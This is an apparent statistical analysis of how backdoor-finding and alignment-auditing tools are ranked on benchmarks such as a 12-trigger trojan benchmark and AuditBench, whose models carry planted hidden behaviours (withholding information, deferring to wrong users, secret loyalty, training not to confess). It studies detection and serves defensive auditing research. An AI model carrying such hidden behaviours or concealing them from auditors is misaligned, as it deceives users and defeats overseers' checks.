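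All five leads are clear for the 12 triggers in the benchmark, but only the last is clear for triggers of this kind in general. The lead for first place, RFLA-Perturb's over RFLA-Gen, changes the most. It is almost three standard errors if the triggers are treated as fixed, and less than half of one if they are treated as a sample.

RFLA-Perturb's lead over SNAFUE is smaller than its lead over target CPPN but better established. SNAFUE builds on the same kind of patches as RFLA-Perturb, so the two tools tend to suit the same triggers. Part of each tool's interaction with the triggers is therefore shared, and cancels when the two are compared. The variance formula assumes that none of it is shared, so it can overstate the error in the difference when one tool is a variant of another.

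An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two tools are equally good. RFLA-Perturb is still the better choice for someone who must pick one tool for an unknown trigger of this kind and has no other information. But the interval is wide, so if RFLA-Gen takes fewer resources to run, a lead of 0.06 on 12 triggers is a poor reason to avoid it.

### When the smaller error is the right one

One reply is that a benchmark doesn't have to be a sample of anything. If the claim is that RFLA-Perturb did better than RFLA-Gen on these 12 triggers, then RFLA-Gen's failure on the fork is part of the result and shouldn't be counted as error. The only uncertainty is whether other people would have given similar answers, so the standard error of at most 0.020 is correct.

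Some decisions depend only on how tools perform on the triggers and networks tested. The organisers of the SaTML competition could award the prize for beating the record without knowing how an entry would do on triggers beyond the twelve it was judged on. The same is true of a developer who changes a tool and wants to check that it still finds the same backdoors.

Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd, who criticise treating stimuli as fixed in tests of implicit attitudes, accept that a researcher who does so can still generalise to new participants, but only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli. The disagreement is therefore about what people want to conclude from the benchmark, and both sides can use the same formula.

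In an intermediate case, the researcher draws J triggers at random from a complete list of the N that matter. The interaction term is then multiplied by (1 − J/N). The term disappears if the benchmark covers the whole list, which is the fixed case, and is unchanged if the list is endless. With 12 triggers out of 24 and the illustrative figures, the standard error is 0.061. A researcher can therefore justify a smaller standard error by naming the list, but it is inconsistent to call the triggers fixed and then recommend a tool for other triggers.

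Even the smaller error applies to one network, and the scores could change if someone trained it again with the same triggers.

### What the published verdicts claim

Many of Casper and colleagues' verdicts are about their own benchmark. They write that robust feature-level adversaries, the family that includes RFLA-Perturb, performed best overall "on our benchmark", and they describe TABOR and the Fourier tools as unsuccessful. The smaller error is enough to support claims like these.

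Twelve triggers aren't always enough to separate the tools. The paper's findings list the two RFLA tools and SNAFUE as the best individual methods, but the caption of its results figure adds target CPPN. Target CPPN's mean is only 0.01 below SNAFUE's, and a gap that small could come from judging error alone, so the results give no good reason to leave target CPPN off the list.

Casper and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their finding that visualising inner neurons was less effective than visualising the output neuron for the target label. They say this suggests that it is difficult to learn about a network's overall behaviour by studying only certain internal neurons. This claim is about networks and behaviours in general, so it relies on treating the triggers as a sample.

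The scores offer little support for the claim that the target version of a tool beats the inner version. Target CPPN leads inner CPPN by 0.13, but the interval for triggers of this kind includes zero. The two Fourier tools, which make the same comparison but encode the image differently, both have a mean of 0.118. Casper and colleagues also argue from theory that networks probably recognise a trigger through patterns across many neurons. They may well be right, but their claim rests mostly on that theory rather than on the scores.

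They do warn that, because they used multiple-choice questions and "only 12 trojans", "results may be sensitive to aspects of the ...". They add that their three types of trigger don't cover every kind of feature that could make a network fail. The intervals above give a rough idea of how seriously to take the first warning, but not the second, because scores on patches, styles and objects contain no information about other types of trigger.

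### The triggers were never a random sample

*How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2025 statistics tutorial, describes the stimuli in an experiment as a random sample of those the researcher could have presented. The benchmark's triggers are not a random sample, because Casper and colleagues picked them, aiming for visually diverse objects that the public would easily recognise. They could draw the target labels at random because ImageNet supplies a list of classes, but nobody has a list of all possible triggers.

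Strictly speaking, then, formulas for random samples don't apply. The wider intervals describe how results would vary if the researchers picked 12 more triggers in a similar way and their choices behaved like random draws.

Hand-picking the triggers could make those intervals too wide or too narrow. Choosing different types of trigger might spread the scores more than random selection would, which would overstate the error. But choosing only recognisable triggers might hide variation. For example, a tool that produces clear pictures of nameable objects would score well on this set and might do badly on a trigger with no name.

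The first possibility can be checked for RFLA-Perturb's lead over RFLA-Gen by treating patches, styles and objects as three fixed groups, so that only the triggers within each group count as sampled. RFLA-Perturb leads by 0.09 on patches, by nothing on styles and by 0.09 on objects. These results are so close that removing the differences between groups doesn't reduce the standard error of the lead, which rises from 0.13 to 0.15. The uncertainty comes from differences between triggers of the same type. Among the patches, for example, RFLA-Perturb wins by 0.83 on the clownfish and loses by 0.59 on the strawberry.

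Removing a trigger and ranking the tools again requires none of these formulas. Without the fork trigger, RFLA-Gen comes first by 0.02.

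## The case for describing each tool's strengths instead of ranking

The differences between triggers make it hard to say which tool is best, but they may also be the most useful part of the results. RFLA-Perturb did well on the fork and badly on the strawberry, while RFLA-Gen did the reverse. That is a reason to use both tools, but someone who saw only the averages would probably use just RFLA-Perturb.

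### The argument for a toolbox

Based on their own benchmark, Casper and colleagues recommend building a toolbox of methods instead of looking for one best method. Each feature synthesis method is limited in the images it can produce, and different limits suit different triggers. For example, RFLA-Perturb produces only images that its generator can make, and SNAFUE returns only photographs from its collection.

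The tools' scores show that different tools find different triggers. Four tools each scored highest on at least one of the eight patch and object triggers. The highest scores for each of these triggers average 0.89, while RFLA-Perturb averages 0.65.

The evidence that combining tools helps in practice is much weaker. Showing people all nine tools' images beat showing them RFLA-Perturb's alone by only about two percentage points, which Casper and colleagues say isn't statistically significant. If the 12 triggers count as a sample, the 95% interval for the lead runs from −10 to 13 percentage points. The combined images also never beat the best single tool for a given trigger. With RFLA-Gen's images alone, 86% of people chose the donut, but only 45% did when they also saw the other eight tools' images. The unhelpful images probably misled people, or at least distracted them from the good ones.

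In their report on the SaTML competition, Casper and colleagues write that none of the four featured entries "Pareto dominated" another, meaning that none did at least as well as another on every trigger and better on at least one. They must mean the first challenge, because two of these entries had perfect scores in the second and so dominated the other two.

If one tool doesn't beat another on every trigger, that is only weak evidence that the two have different strengths. A clearly better tool that wins on any given trigger with probability 0.8 would win on all 12 with probability 0.8¹², or about 7%. In the 2023 benchmark, target Fourier scored higher than even RFLA-Perturb on two of the style triggers, where the scores are mostly noise.

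### Two hidden behaviours and one distracting tool

AuditBench has a clearer example of tools with different strengths. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a program in which AI agents test a language model in many scenarios, turning each short seed instruction into a conversation with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on every target model with 106 seeds, three times each, and kept the 50 transcripts that a judging model scored as most concerning or bizarre. The investigator could read these transcripts and still chat with the target.

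They report results for two planted behaviours. One makes the model withhold information from users who might harm animals, and the other makes it agree with users who are wrong. Each behaviour has four target models and 16 runs per model, so each cell has 64 runs.

| Planted behaviour | Chat only | Chat and Petri transcripts | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal welfare | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 | 60 of 64 |
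| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Both | 77 of 128 (0.60) | 78 of 128 (0.61) | 101 of 128 (0.79) |

The averages are almost identical, but using the better option for each behaviour would raise the success rate to 0.79. To do that, an auditor would have to know already which behaviour the model had. Sheshadri and colleagues also picked out these two behaviours because they contrast. Over all 14 behaviours, the transcripts lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%.

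The fall from 60 to 37 is surprising because the investigator gained the transcripts without losing anything. Sheshadri and colleagues found that when the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as in chat-only runs. In half of the runs with summaries, it used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Most of Petri's default seeds concern sabotage, which has little to do with animal welfare. The result could change with other seeds, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has since added 70 scenarios.

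An auditor could avoid the distraction by making two separate runs. If the runs are independent and succeed with probabilities p and r, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). One run of each kind would find the animal welfare behaviour 97% of the time and the deferring behaviour 74% of the time, for an average of 0.85. But two Petri runs would also average 0.85, and two chat-only runs would average 0.73. Running Petri twice could therefore give most of the gain from mixing the two options. These figures probably overstate the benefit of repetition, because a tool that fails on a model once may well fail again for the same reason. Two runs also get twenty guesses instead of ten.

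Thomas M. Cover constructed a more extreme mathematical example with two tests. The first test makes fewer errors if an experimenter can make only one observation. If the experimenter can make two, using the second test twice makes fewer errors than using the first twice or using each once.

### What a tool adds to a set

A tool's marginal contribution to a set of tools is how much more the set finds once the tool joins it. If v(S) is the share of planted flaws that at least one tool in S finds, the marginal contribution of tool t is

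v(S with t) − v(S)

Take three invented tools and ten planted flaws, one of which no tool finds.

| Tool | Flaws found | Score alone | Contribution to the other two | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 1 to 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| E | 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| F | 7 to 9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The two top-ranked tools, D and E, find six flaws between them. D and F find nine, because F finds three that D misses, while E finds only flaws that D also finds. Marginal contribution can also mislead, because D adds just 0.1 to the other two when E finds most of the same flaws, yet removing both D and E would lose six of the nine flaws that the three tools find together.

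Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, explain that scoring each algorithm separately rewards near-copies, while scoring each by what it adds to the rest penalises them. They recommend the Shapley value, which averages a tool's marginal contribution over every order in which the tools could join the set. In this example, this splits the credit for each flaw equally among the tools that find it, and F overtakes E.

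In the 2023 benchmark, the top two tools aren't the highest-scoring pair. If a pair's score on each trigger is the higher of its two tools' scores, RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen, which rank first and second, average 0.61, while RFLA-Gen and target CPPN, which rank second and fourth, average 0.62. The difference has a standard error of 0.05, so either pair could be better on other triggers. Adding third-ranked SNAFUE to RFLA-Perturb raises the average by only 0.04 because the two tools are so similar, while adding target CPPN raises it by 0.08. These figures assume that someone always picks the more helpful tool's images, which people in the combined survey evidently couldn't do.

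Fréchette and colleagues applied their method to competitions for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Xu, Hutter and colleagues, in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, had already measured how much each solver contributed to a system that chooses between them. LIACS's *Sparkle SAT Challenge 2018* ranked entries by marginal contribution, so a competition can reward a specialist and still have a leaderboard.

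However, choosing between solvers is easier than choosing between interpretability tools. An algorithm selector picks a promising algorithm for each problem based on the problem's characteristics (Lindauer, Hoos and colleagues, 2015). It can measure those characteristics because the formula to be solved is available to inspect. An auditor has some relevant information, such as whether a clean copy of the network is available, but doesn't know whether the trigger is an object, such as a fork, or an image style.

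Tools can also help each other in ways that v(S) leaves out. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigator that used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. It would be hard to divide the credit between the two steps.

### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

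A description of strengths is most useful if they follow the type of flaw. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested this by planting shortcuts in text classifiers. A shortcut here is a made-up word, or a combination of them, that gives away the label. They used three types:

- Single word: one made-up word means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Word in context: the same words determine the label only when a third made-up word is also present.
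- Ordered pair: both words are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The doctored examples increased the training data by 20%. Classifiers trained on the mixture got nearly every doctored test example right, while classifiers trained on the original data did no better than chance. Bastings and colleagues could therefore be confident that the first group used the shortcuts.

They compared four families of attribution method. The gradient method measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's numerical representation. Gradient times input multiplies that response by the representation itself. Integrated gradients averages the response along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME hides random words and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. Each method's score is the share of its top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut,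 using only the top word for the first type of shortcut and the top two for the others.

The next table gives scores on short texts labelled by sentiment, using one version of each method for each network. The LSTM is an older design that processes text word by word, and BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
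| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

On the LSTM, three methods tied on single words. Of the three, gradient times input was the worst on words in context and the best on ordered pairs. The same thing happened on the two other datasets, so it is hard to dismiss as an accident, although every score comes from a single training run.

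The BERT results support ranking the tools. The gradient method came first, or within 0.01 of first, on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, so a ranking would have worked well for someone using BERT. It would have misled someone using an LSTM, where the same method found only about half the words in the two-word shortcuts. Scores can also differ widely between versions of the same method. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking its length lowered the score for single-word shortcuts on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4.

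These classifiers are small and old by current standards. Casper and colleagues' later test of attribution methods used only patch triggers, so it can't show whether the order depends on the type of trigger. AuditBench tests a different kind of tool on a much larger language model, and its results depend heavily on the type of flaw. For two of the models that praise Anthropic researchers, one tool had the model write the user's side of many conversations. Some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. Chat alone rarely revealed it, and none of the tools that inspect or alter the model's internal activity helped.

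Another AuditBench model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Chat alone exposed this in one run of 16. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can label, raised the count to eight. This gain is not a distinctive strength, because three other tools each raised the count to 14 or 15. On this model, the sparse autoencoder would probably add little to a set that already contained one of those tools.

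### Four triggers of each type

A profile of each tool's strengths needs more data than a ranking does. If scores on the 12-trigger benchmark vary as much within a trigger type as they do overall, the standard error of a tool's lead on one type's four triggers is about 1.7 (√3) times that of its lead on all 12.

SNAFUE and target CPPN have nearly the same average but appear to suit different triggers. SNAFUE leads by 0.32 on objects, and target CPPN leads by 0.33 on patches. If we treat the four triggers of each type as a sample, both 95% intervals include zero, running from −0.23 to 0.87 for SNAFUE's lead on objects and from −0.29 to 0.95 for target CPPN's lead on patches. The contrast is also one of the sharpest in the table, so chance has probably exaggerated it.

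The type of trigger explains some of the variation. Giving each tool separate averages for patches, styles and objects lowers the sum of the squared remainders by 38%, from 6.21 for the whole benchmark to 3.87. Sorting the triggers into three groups at random would lower it by 18% on average. Part of the difference arises because every tool does badly on styles, so the better tools can't score much higher than the others there. But most of the variation remains within the types, so knowing that a trigger is a patch isn't enough to predict very well which tool will find it.

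A team that can use only one tool still has to turn the profile into a single choice. Suppose it is choosing between SNAFUE and target CPPN, and thinks the trigger is an object with probability q and otherwise a patch. SNAFUE is the better choice if 0.32q is greater than 0.33(1 − q), or q is above about 0.51. The result is still a ranking, but the team has set the weights itself instead of accepting those implied by Casper and colleagues' choice of triggers. It can do this only if the researchers publish the score for every trigger.

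## Whether trials that share a network or a judge are independent

Casper and colleagues planted all 12 of the 2023 benchmark's triggers in one network, and the 100 people who saw a tool's images answered questions about every trigger. If something about that network or those people helped a tool on one trigger, it may have helped on the others too. In that case, the 12 trials carry less information than the 12 independent trials assumed in the wider intervals.

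### What trials can share

A shared influence distorts a ranking only if it affects some tools more than others. If a network learned all its backdoors weakly and every tool's score fell by 0.1, the paired differences would stay the same. But if the network happened to suit tool A, A's lead would be too large on every trigger, and averaging over the triggers wouldn't correct it.

Most of the things that trials share can have both effects.

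| What the trials share | Effect that cancels in a paired difference | Effect that doesn't cancel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trained network | It learned every backdoor weakly | It responds to features that one tool draws well |
| The same participants for every trigger | None, if each tool has its own group | A more careful group raises its own tool's scores |
| The same source images | Cluttered photographs make the trigger harder for every tool to locate | Clutter misleads tools that respond to edges more than it misleads others |
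| One behaviour, planted several ways | The behaviour is obvious in ordinary conversation | One tool's standard questions happen to touch on it |
| One AI judge | It rejects loosely worded guesses from every tool | It accepts a kind of near miss that one tool often produces |

### The effective number of trials

Suppose that each of J trials has variance σ² and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their sum has two parts. The J variances contribute σ² each, and the J(J − 1) ordered pairs of different trials contribute rσ² each. Dividing the sum by J gives the mean, and divides the variance by J²:

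Var(mean) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)rσ²] / J² = (σ²/J) × [1 + (J − 1)r]

With independent trials, the variance would be σ²/J. The correlation multiplies this by the last bracket, so the effective number of trials is

J / [1 + (J − 1)r]

With 12 trials and a correlation r of 0.3, the effective number of independent trials is 12/4.3, or about 2.8. Adding trials of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At this correlation, even a thousand trials would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones.

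For a ranking, r should be the correlation between paired differences. Raw scores can be highly correlated without making the ranking less reliable, as long as the shared part cancels in the differences.

The problem can't be detected from the scores. An influence that raises all 12 scores equally changes their mean but not their distances from it, and the usual standard error depends only on those distances. The variance calculated from the scores will average (1 − r)σ² instead of σ². With 12 trials and r = 0.3, the true standard error is about 2.5 times the usual estimate.

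Each participant in the 2023 survey gave 12 answers, which may be slightly correlated, perhaps because some people are better at such puzzles. The judging error of 0.020 in one tool's lead over another assumed that these answers were independent. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the error to 0.030 and widen the interval for RFLA-Perturb's lead over RFLA-Gen on these 12 triggers from 0.02–0.10 to roughly 0.00–0.12. Having the same people judge every tool would have cancelled the differences between groups, but it would also have let people learn from one survey to the next, which separate groups prevent.

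### Twelve triggers in one network

The network may matter much more. The earlier formula for the variance of a lead had one term for the tool-by-trigger interaction and another for judging error. A tool may also suit some networks better than others, whatever the trigger. If U is the variance of this tool-by-network interaction and N is the number of networks, the formula becomes

Var(lead) = 2U/N + 2V/J + 2W/(JK)

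As before, V is the variance of the tool-by-trigger interaction, W is the variance of one person's answer, J is the number of triggers and K is the number of judges per tool. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the last two terms add up to 0.007, which on their own give the lead a standard error of 0.084. Suppose the tool-by-network interaction has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its variance U is 0.01. With a single network, the first term is then 0.02, and the standard error rises to about 0.16.

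More triggers don't reduce the first term. With unlimited triggers and judges, the standard error would still be 0.14. The paired differences in this example have a correlation of about 0.19, so the 12 triggers give about as much precision as four independent ones.

The value of 0.1 is a guess, and the 2023 results can't provide a better one. A tool's average in this network combines its average over all networks with the effect of this particular network, and separating the two requires testing the tool in another network. The SaTML competition used the same network, so its results can't separate them either.

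The size of U also depends on which other networks the ranking is meant to cover. Casper and colleagues planted their backdoors by training a pretrained network for two more passes over the data. Repeating this from the same starting network would probably give a similar result, so U might be small. A different architecture could change the ranking much more. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, for example, the gradient method was a good choice for BERT but a poor one for the LSTM. A standard error that covers only repeated training may therefore be far too small for someone choosing a tool for a different kind of network.

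### Triggers that interfere with one another

Planting many backdoors in one network saves work, but the backdoors may affect each other. Li, He and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* by planting ten kinds of trigger together in networks that classify small images. In one version, all ten triggers led to the same target label, and in another, the triggers had randomly chosen targets.

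The table shows how often some of the triggers worked when each appeared in 1% of the training images. The figures are averages over four network designs.

| Trigger | Same target | Random targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkerboard patch | 100.0% | 51.6% |
| Altered checkerboard patch | 99.8% | 41.8% |
| Optimised patch | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Image blended over the whole picture | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Average of all ten | 98.5% | 86.4% |

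The two checkerboards look alike, and they lost about half their effect when they no longer shared a target. The other two triggers in the table were unaffected. Since the triggers and the share of poisoned images stayed the same, the most likely explanation is that the network confused the checkerboards. Their success rates add up to 93%, which would make sense if the network usually noticed a checkerboard but often gave it the other one's label.

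Li and colleagues also planted triggers one after another in a single network. A one-pixel trigger worked on 92% of images at first, on 41% after they planted a second trigger and on 2% after a third. The checkerboard patch's success rate fell to 45% as they added more triggers, then went back up to 100% when they added one that they think has a similar pixel pattern.

Casper and colleagues planted their triggers together, so overwriting of this kind is less of a concern. Their success rates also show that the network rarely confused the patches. The smiley face made it answer "bullfrog" on 95.8% of images, so at most 4.2% can have gone to another backdoor's target. The object triggers are harder to judge because they worked on only 31% to 43% of images. Competition from other backdoors and the imperfect object detector could both be part of the reason. Planting each object backdoor in its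 own network would test whether competition lowered the success rates.

Interference could also handicap a particular tool. Li and colleagues found that several methods for detecting backdoored networks did poorly when the triggers had different targets. One of these methods, Neural Cleanse, is a simpler predecessor of TABOR. It finds the smallest change that produces each label, then looks for a label that needs an unusually small one. If many labels have backdoors, none of them stands out. A tool with this weakness would do worse on all 12 triggers than in networks with one backdoor each, so the loss wouldn't average out across them. This probably didn't affect TABOR in the 2023 benchmark, though, because TABOR was given the target label.

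AuditBench avoids interference between planted flaws by putting only one behaviour in each model. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the original model's existing oddities, which all the variants may have inherited. An investigator that reports one of these oddities gets no credit, even though the finding is real, so the scoring penalises tools that are good at finding strange behaviour of any kind.

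### AuditBench's 896 runs per tool

AuditBench runs each tool 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 896 runs per tool. Sheshadri and colleagues say in their summary that 16 runs per model give reliable estimates of a tool's success rate. If a tool succeeded in 58% of its runs and the runs were independent, the standard error of its success rate would be √(0.58 × 0.42/896), or about 0.016.

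The 56 models contain only 14 behaviours, each planted in four models, so each behaviour accounts for 64 of the 896 runs. If two runs on the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.3 and runs on different behaviours have none, the variance is 1 + 63 × 0.3 = 19.9 times as large as it would be if all the runs were independent. The standard error rises to 0.074, and the 896 runs give about as much precision as 45 independent runs.

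The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but the published results suggest that the real value is at least as high for an investigator with chat alone. When each result is either right or wrong, the correlation is the variance of the true success rate across behaviours, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. Investigators with chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of all runs, including 94% of those on the animal welfare behaviour and 27% of those on the behaviour of deferring to users. These figures would imply a correlation of about 0.1 even if the other 12 behaviours were all equally easy.

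The behaviours clearly weren't equally easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues write that chat alone reliably reveals flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, but often doesn't reveal behaviours such as a secret loyalty. If "reliably" means in 90% of runs, the correlation is at least 0.5, and the 896 runs provide less information than 30 independent ones would.

This correlation affects a tool's average score, but much of it may cancel when tools are compared, because a behaviour that shows up in almost every reply is easy to find with any tool. The reliability of a ranking depends on how much the difference between two tools' scores on the same behaviour varies from one behaviour to the next.

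The two behaviours with published counts give a lower limit on that variation for one comparison. The investigator's success rate was 35.5% with chat alone and 30.9% when Petri's transcripts were added, a drop of 4.6 percentage points. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of this drop would be 2.2 points and the 95% interval would run from 0.2 to 9.0 points. That interval excludes zero, so under the independence assumption the transcripts lower the success rate.

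Treating each behaviour as one trial gives 14 paired differences. Chat alone leads by 0.36 on animal welfare and trails by 0.38 on deferring to users. The variation is smallest if the other 12 differences are identical, in which case each must be about 0.055 for the average to be 0.046. The standard error is then 0.039, and the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.13. Any variation among the other 12 would make it wider.

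The investigator did worse with the transcripts on AuditBench's 14 behaviours, but this is weak evidence that it would do worse on other behaviours of the same kind. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours for their contrast, but that doesn't change the conclusion, because both belong to the 14 and count towards the variation among them either way.

The 16 runs on a single model share the behaviour and can also share the tool's output. With Petri, all 16 investigators could read the same 50 saved transcripts. If those transcripts happened to miss the behaviour, they were unhelpful in all 16 runs. Some other tools can produce new material in each run, such as the scaffolded tools, which use a second language model to write many varied prompts. The 16 runs therefore show how much the investigator's performance varies with either kind of tool, but they show how much the tool's output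 varies only if the tool produces new material each time.

### Clustered standard errors

Treating each behaviour as one trial is a simple case of clustering. A cluster is a group of trials that share something, such as a behaviour, and a clustered standard error allows any amount of correlation within a cluster but assumes that different clusters are independent. To calculate it, take each trial's distance from the overall mean and add up the distances within each cluster. Then square these totals, add the squares and divide by the square of the number of trials:

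SE² = (1/n²) × Σ (total distance in each cluster)²

If the trials in a cluster are unrelated, their distances mostly cancel and the total stays small, but if they tend to be high or low together, the total is large and so is the standard error. This method therefore doesn't require guessing r. When the clusters are all the same size, the result is almost the same as averaging each cluster first and treating the averages as the data.

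The standard error calculation is unreliable with few clusters. It measures distances from a mean computed from the same clusters, so the distances are too small on average. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side also assumes that the standard error is accurate, but an estimate from a handful of clusters can be far off. If the cluster averages are normally distributed, an uncorrected 95% interval contains the true value about 92% of the time with 14 clusters and only 81% with four.

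Both errors have simple corrections when the clusters are of equal size. Multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, removes the first error. Replacing 1.96 with a larger number allows for the second. This number is 2.16 for 14 clusters, as in the interval for Petri above, and 3.18 for four. With two clusters it is 12.7, which usually makes the interval too wide to be useful.

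No correction for clustering works when there is only one cluster. If the 12 triggers in the 2023 benchmark form one cluster because they share a network, the formula adds up the differences between their scores and their mean, which always sum to zero. The standard error is then exactly zero, however much the tools' performance would vary in other networks.

Clustering also accounts only for the grouping the analyst chose. AuditBench's 56 models fall into 14 clusters by behaviour, but they also fall into four by training procedure, because Sheshadri and colleagues combined two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it. They form a single cluster by original model, since all are variants of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues say the tools may perform differently on other models, and they have planted the same behaviours in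 a second model, Qwen 3 14B, so other researchers could check.

### A fault in half of the models

Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in their own benchmark that shows why the grouping by training procedure matters. In 2,240 of the 11,060 investigation transcripts they scanned (20.3%), the model continued past the end of its answer and invented the user's next message. All but five of these cases came from models trained with KTO, one of the two methods for discouraging confessions. KTO trains a model on examples of good and bad responses, and an average of 11.2% of the pairs in the training data had a user's message where the good response should have been.

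Half of the benchmark's models had this training, and they account for 448 runs per tool. More runs on the same models would have repeated the fault instead of averaging it out. Grouping the runs by behaviour wouldn't have exposed it either, because every behaviour had models with and without the fault.

The fault may also have made one AuditBench tool's advantage over chat alone look smaller than it was. The tool makes a model write the user's side of a conversation. Models with the fault did this unprompted, so an investigator with only chat may have received some of the same clues.

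Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst affected model, the share of responses flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. They also checked three of the retrained models for other side effects. These models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance at following instructions, but they sometimes made up facts or went off topic. The researchers acknowledge that their checks could have missed subtler problems.

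### One investigator and one judge

Every run in AuditBench also uses the same investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. If it is generally poor at forming hypotheses, every tool scores lower. But some of its weaknesses affect only certain tools. For example, it didn't call the text completion tool in most of the runs that offered it. The scaffolded versions of the tools do more of the work for the investigator and get better results. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that this gap may narrow as investigators become more capable. If it does, the ranking could change even with the same tools and target models.

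The same language model also writes the prompts for the scaffolded tools, runs the conversations for Petri and filters the output of the sparse autoencoder. Any blind spot it has could affect both the evidence these tools produce and how the investigator interprets it. The effect on the tools' evidence doesn't arise when the investigator has only chat.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned some tools on 12 of the target models, covering six behaviours. They used these models to choose settings such as how strongly to alter a model's internal activity and how much of the sparse autoencoder's output to discard. This may have given the tuned tools an advantage on those 12 models, which include the one where the sparse autoencoder raised the count from one success to eight. Leaving the 12 models out of the averages would remove the most direct form of this advantage, though the tools might still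 benefit on other models with the same six behaviours.

The choice of AI judge could also change the ranking of tools. One planted behaviour makes the model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy. A more lenient judge might accept "sycophancy" as close enough, which would raise Petri's score more than that of a tool whose output never pointed to the behaviour. Researchers could test this by keeping the guesses from each run and having a second judge mark them, without running the investigations again.

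## Whether the order survives a change of metric or summary

Researchers can get a different ranking from the same networks, triggers and tool outputs by scoring the outputs differently. Lin and colleagues scored seven attribution methods in more than one way, and different methods often did better depending on the scoring.

### Two scores for the same heat maps

Of the 36 networks that Lin and colleagues backdoored, 18 have a single backdoor, triggered by a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The square is either always in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The researchers planted each of these six triggers in three image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet). The other 18 networks have eight target labels each, with a different small trigger for each label. Each network fills one row of the published tables, so each score comes from a single training run. If a tool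 does badly in a row, the cause could be the trigger or random variation in that training run.

Four of the methods use gradients. Backpropagation shades each pixel by its gradient. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals, which gives a sharper picture. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, which still holds information about position. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. The other three methods, occlusion, LIME and feature ablation, change parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. Feature ablation alters pixels in groups.

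Lin and colleagues scored the box around each method's highlighted area in two main ways. The first was intersection over union (IOU), the overlap score described earlier. The second was the recovering rate (RR), which measures whether the box contains what caused the wrong answer. To calculate it, they put the original image's pixels back inside the box and counted how often the network returned to the correct label.

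The next table gives both scores, IOU before RR, for the six VGG-16 networks with a single backdoor.

| Trigger | Backprop. | Guided backprop. | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Occlusion | Feature ablation | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner, 20 px | 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.88 | 0.26 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.42 / 0.94 | 0.56 / 0.98 |
| Corner, 40 px | 0.32 / 0.45 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.45 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.56 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.75 |
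| Corner, 60 px | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.64 | 0.43 / 0.60 |
| Random, 20 px | 0.53 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.91 | 0.23 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.93 |
| Random, 40 px | 0.46 / 0.89 | 0.53 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.27 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| Random, 60 px | 0.47 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.68 |
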